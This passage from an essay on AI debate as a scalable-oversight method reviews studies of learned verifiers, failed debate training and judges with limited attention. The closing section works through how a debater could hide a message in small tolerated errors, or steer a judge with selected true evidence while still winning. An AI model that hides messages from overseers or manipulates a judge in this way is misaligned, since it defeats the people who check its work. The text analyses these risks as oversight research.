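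The experiment therefore tests whether honest play wins with a fallible judge, and largely assumes optimal play. It can't test the PSPACE theorem, because its game has six moves and one fixed judge and never grows. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judging rule to suit the problem, whereas the experiment started with the judge.

### Verifiers that learn what to ask

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained the verifier as well as the provers. Mathematicians worked out the verifier's questions in advance for the sum-check protocol, but this verifier is a neural network that has to learn what to ask from examples with known answers.

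A theorem shows that this can work in principle. Suppose the verifier commits to a strategy, a single prover responds as well as it can, and both players' objectives depend on the verifier's worst-case errors. If the problem has a valid proof system, the game's approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. The theorem doesn't show how to reach such an equilibrium. Ordinary training reduces the average error on a sample of inputs, so a verifier that is right on average may still be easy to fool on particular inputs.

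The experiments compare four setups. In theory, a single message from one prover reaches NP, debate and a conversation with one prover both reach PSPACE, and two isolated provers reach NEXP.

The first task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points have the same structure, the reverse of the question in Merlin and Arthur's game. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier's number of layers so that it couldn't always decide alone. Conversation with one prover worked best, and verifiers learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. Debate, isolated provers and the single message brought no improvement.

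The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. This method requires the verifier to ask a question, and it is harder to learn with two provers. So the arrangement with the highest complexity class did worse than one with a lower class because it was harder to train. Irving's "everything else equal" sets aside such cases. The task also couldn't show an advantage for the higher classes, because it is in NP. A relabelling that turns one network into the other is a short proof that they match.

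The second task was closer to real oversight. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language. For each programming problem, the researchers took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In each of eight rounds, the researchers generated conversations, kept those in which the verifier had guessed correctly, and trained the models on them.

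Every arrangement did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The arrangement with one prover and the one with two isolated provers gave the largest gains in accuracy, around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day approximated worst-case performance by running each test item ten times and counting the items the verifier got wrong every time. The arrangement with two isolated provers did best on this measure.

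Part of the advantage may come from the training method. Keeping only correct guesses made both the debate verifier and the lone verifier too quick to reject programs. When the researchers replaced some of the guesses with the true answers, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive arrangements changed little. The original gain of 11% therefore can't all be due to the provers' help. The change also improved every arrangement's worst-case results, especially debate's.

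This experiment tests whether a verifier can learn to benefit from provers it has no reason to trust. The verifier's errors come from its own limits, as a person's would, but it trained on correct answers, which human overseers often don't have. Soundness would require it to withstand every possible prover, but the experiment tested it only against the provers it trained with. The complexity-class labels played no part in the results. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety. They add that the training partly teaches a strong model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might work on people too.

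Hammond and Adam-Day summarise three earlier studies with language models, all from 2024. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. But the benefit over judging without help was fairly small, which they suggested was partly because the models hadn't been trained to debate. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate, and the judge became more accurate in debate but not in consultancy. Kirchner and colleagues trained single provers over several rounds of reinforcement learning. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to mislead.

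These results suggest that practice at debating can help a judge, which gives some support for linking good play to honesty. They come from particular sets of questions, so they don't show that honest play wins in general, and they aren't evidence about any complexity class.

### A prover that hardly changed

Buhl and colleagues suggested fine-tuning an existing language model through a debate protocol that meets the theory's requirements. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true.

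The experiments used multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same Llama model with one billion parameters, and later runs used versions with three and eight billion. At the end of each debate, larger commercial models judged the last claim several times, and the majority verdict decided the outcome. Bob trained after every batch of debates to bring his probabilities closer to these models' verdicts. Alice trained after every fifth batch, with rewards for exposing Bob's mistakes and for breaking down claims in ways that led to correct answers.

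Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely differed from the original model's. The larger versions did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter model trained for four days.

In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim she was supposed to break up. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though he could see the passage.

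Guan and Hou gave Bob a verdict on every subclaim he had estimated, whereas the theory's version gives him one only on the last claim. This made the setup easier for him in one important respect, so his failure to improve is more striking. But the verdicts were noisy, and a subclaim that doesn't follow from its parent is hard to label or learn from.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't reliably translate into something this kind of training can learn, and they call the failure structural rather than a result of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that the failure is structural, because they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. A one-billion-parameter model that can't break up a claim coherently would fail under almost any incentives. An experiment could show that the incentives are at fault only if debaters who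 were competent at both roles still didn't become honest. Guan and Hou also say that their results don't refute the protocol.

So the experiment tested whether training finds good play, and for these models it didn't. It can't show whether good play would have been honest, because the debaters never played well. It also didn't test obfuscated arguments, because Guan and Hou built no examples with hidden flaws. They propose first training Bob on coherent subclaims until his estimates are reliable, then letting Alice train against him, and only then trying deep debates with hidden flaws.

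The results aren't evidence against the PSPACE theorem either, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Guan and Hou incorrectly describe it as a theorem about polynomial-time debaters.

### When the judge runs out of patience

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) assume that the debaters play perfectly and ask what happens when the judge can take in only limited evidence.

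In a model called feature debate, a list of numbers, called features, fully describes the world. The correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on these features. Both debaters know everything, and each states an answer. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N features each. The judge starts with the correct probability of each possible world and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

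If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the worst-case error is as large as possible.

Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 20 of its clauses are fine, and all 20 are. The judge initially gives each clause a 50% chance of being fine, and each debater may reveal ten features. The debater defending the contract reveals ten good clauses, while the opponent talks about irrelevant matters. The judge still gives each of the other ten clauses a 50% chance, and so estimates a 1 in 1,024 chance that the contract is acceptable. Both debaters know this in advance, so their best answer is 1 in 1,024, even though the correct probability is 1.

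An ordinary debate handles this contract easily. Alice claims that all the clauses are fine, and Bob loses if he can't name a bad one. In feature debate, neither debater can make a general claim, and the judge draws no conclusion from Bob's failure to name a bad clause.

The same difference appears when the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at one half until a debater reveals the last relevant feature. With a million features, a debater would have to reveal them all. In the earlier debate about a file of a million bits, the judge read only 23, because Alice had committed to a running record that Bob could attack. Kovařík and Carey recognise that such commitments and high-level claims seem critical to debate's success, and their negative results are about debates without them.

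Some of the failures could still occur in a richer debate. A dishonest debater can raise a point that looks damaging and takes the honest side several replies to rebut. If each objection takes three rounds to rebut, ten take 30. In another example, every new feature reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins.

This suggests a practical test: running the debate with the speaking order reversed and measuring how much the outcome changes. In feature debate, if the order can move the judge's final estimate by δ, some answer that optimal debaters might give is wrong by at least δ/2. The digit experiment shows a similar effect. With four pixels and a liar free to change its claimed digit, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. Making the liar commit to one digit reduced the gap from about 17 percentage points to three.

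The order stops mattering when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like answers from unrelated survey respondents. Each debater then presents the strongest evidence for their side. But a short debate can still mislead the judge if one side has a few strong pieces of evidence and the other has many weak ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds on a true claim. Three pieces of evidence against it each cut the odds to a quarter, and 20 pieces in favour each double them. If each side presents one piece per round, the odds after three rounds are 8 to 64, and the judge gives the claim an 11% chance. With all the evidence, the judge would give it over 99.99%. The judge starts to favour the claim only in the seventh round.

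Kovařík and Carey also find a case in which short debates come close to the truth. Suppose each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N arguments from each side, the possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/2^√N, with √N rounded down. With 100 arguments from each side, the error is at most about a thousandth of the bound on how much the answer can vary.

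All these results concern limits on the judge's attention, not its computing power. The judge can calculate any probability exactly, which is far beyond a polynomial-time program in general, so the results don't place debate in a complexity class. They show that optimal play can produce a false answer when the judge stops listening too soon. They also understate the difficulty of the judge's task, because a real judge would make mistakes in updating on the evidence as well.

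### What else the judge learns

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still come away with other beliefs that a debater chose to plant. Holland and colleagues showed that Alice can hide a message in the small errors that doubly-efficient debate permits, and they treat this as one case of a wider problem. A debater usually has many ways to win with true statements, since it can choose which facts to present, how to frame them and in what order. They model a debater that has a goal besides winning and picks the strategy that best serves that goal while keeping its chance of winning above some threshold.

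Their main example of a second goal is revealing a fact unrelated to the question. Suppose a computation has a million steps, and at each one the next bit of the record is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Alice states a probability of 50.1% for a 1 if the hidden fact is true and 49.9% if it is false. For the least sensitive programs considered earlier, with K = 1, the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, so no objection from Bob would succeed. The chance of a yes verdict changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the record will contain about 501,000 ones if the fact is true and 499,000 if it is false. Anyone who knows the code and counts the ones can tell whether the fact is true about 98% of the time.

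The information per step grows with the square of the shift, so if Alice doubles the shift, she needs about a quarter as many steps.

The overseers of the research agent in the safety case therefore need more than honest answers. The agent could report every result accurately and still steer later decisions through its choice of supporting evidence. Holland and colleagues prove that the rules of one protocol allow this kind of behaviour. They don't test whether trained models develop second goals or would use a debate to pursue them.

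Zero-knowledge proofs are designed for a prover that wants to keep secrets, so they don't directly address this prover, which wants to reveal something. One of Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments is closer to what is needed. They took the task of matching networks and added a second verifier, which tried to draw extra information out of the prover, and a simulator, which knew the correct answer and tried to imitate the conversation without the prover's help. The prover received a penalty whenever its real conversations differed from the imitations, since a difference could carry information beyond the answer. As the researchers raised the penalty, the difference tended to shrink. The networks had only about ten points each, and the experiment didn't include a prover with a goal of its own.
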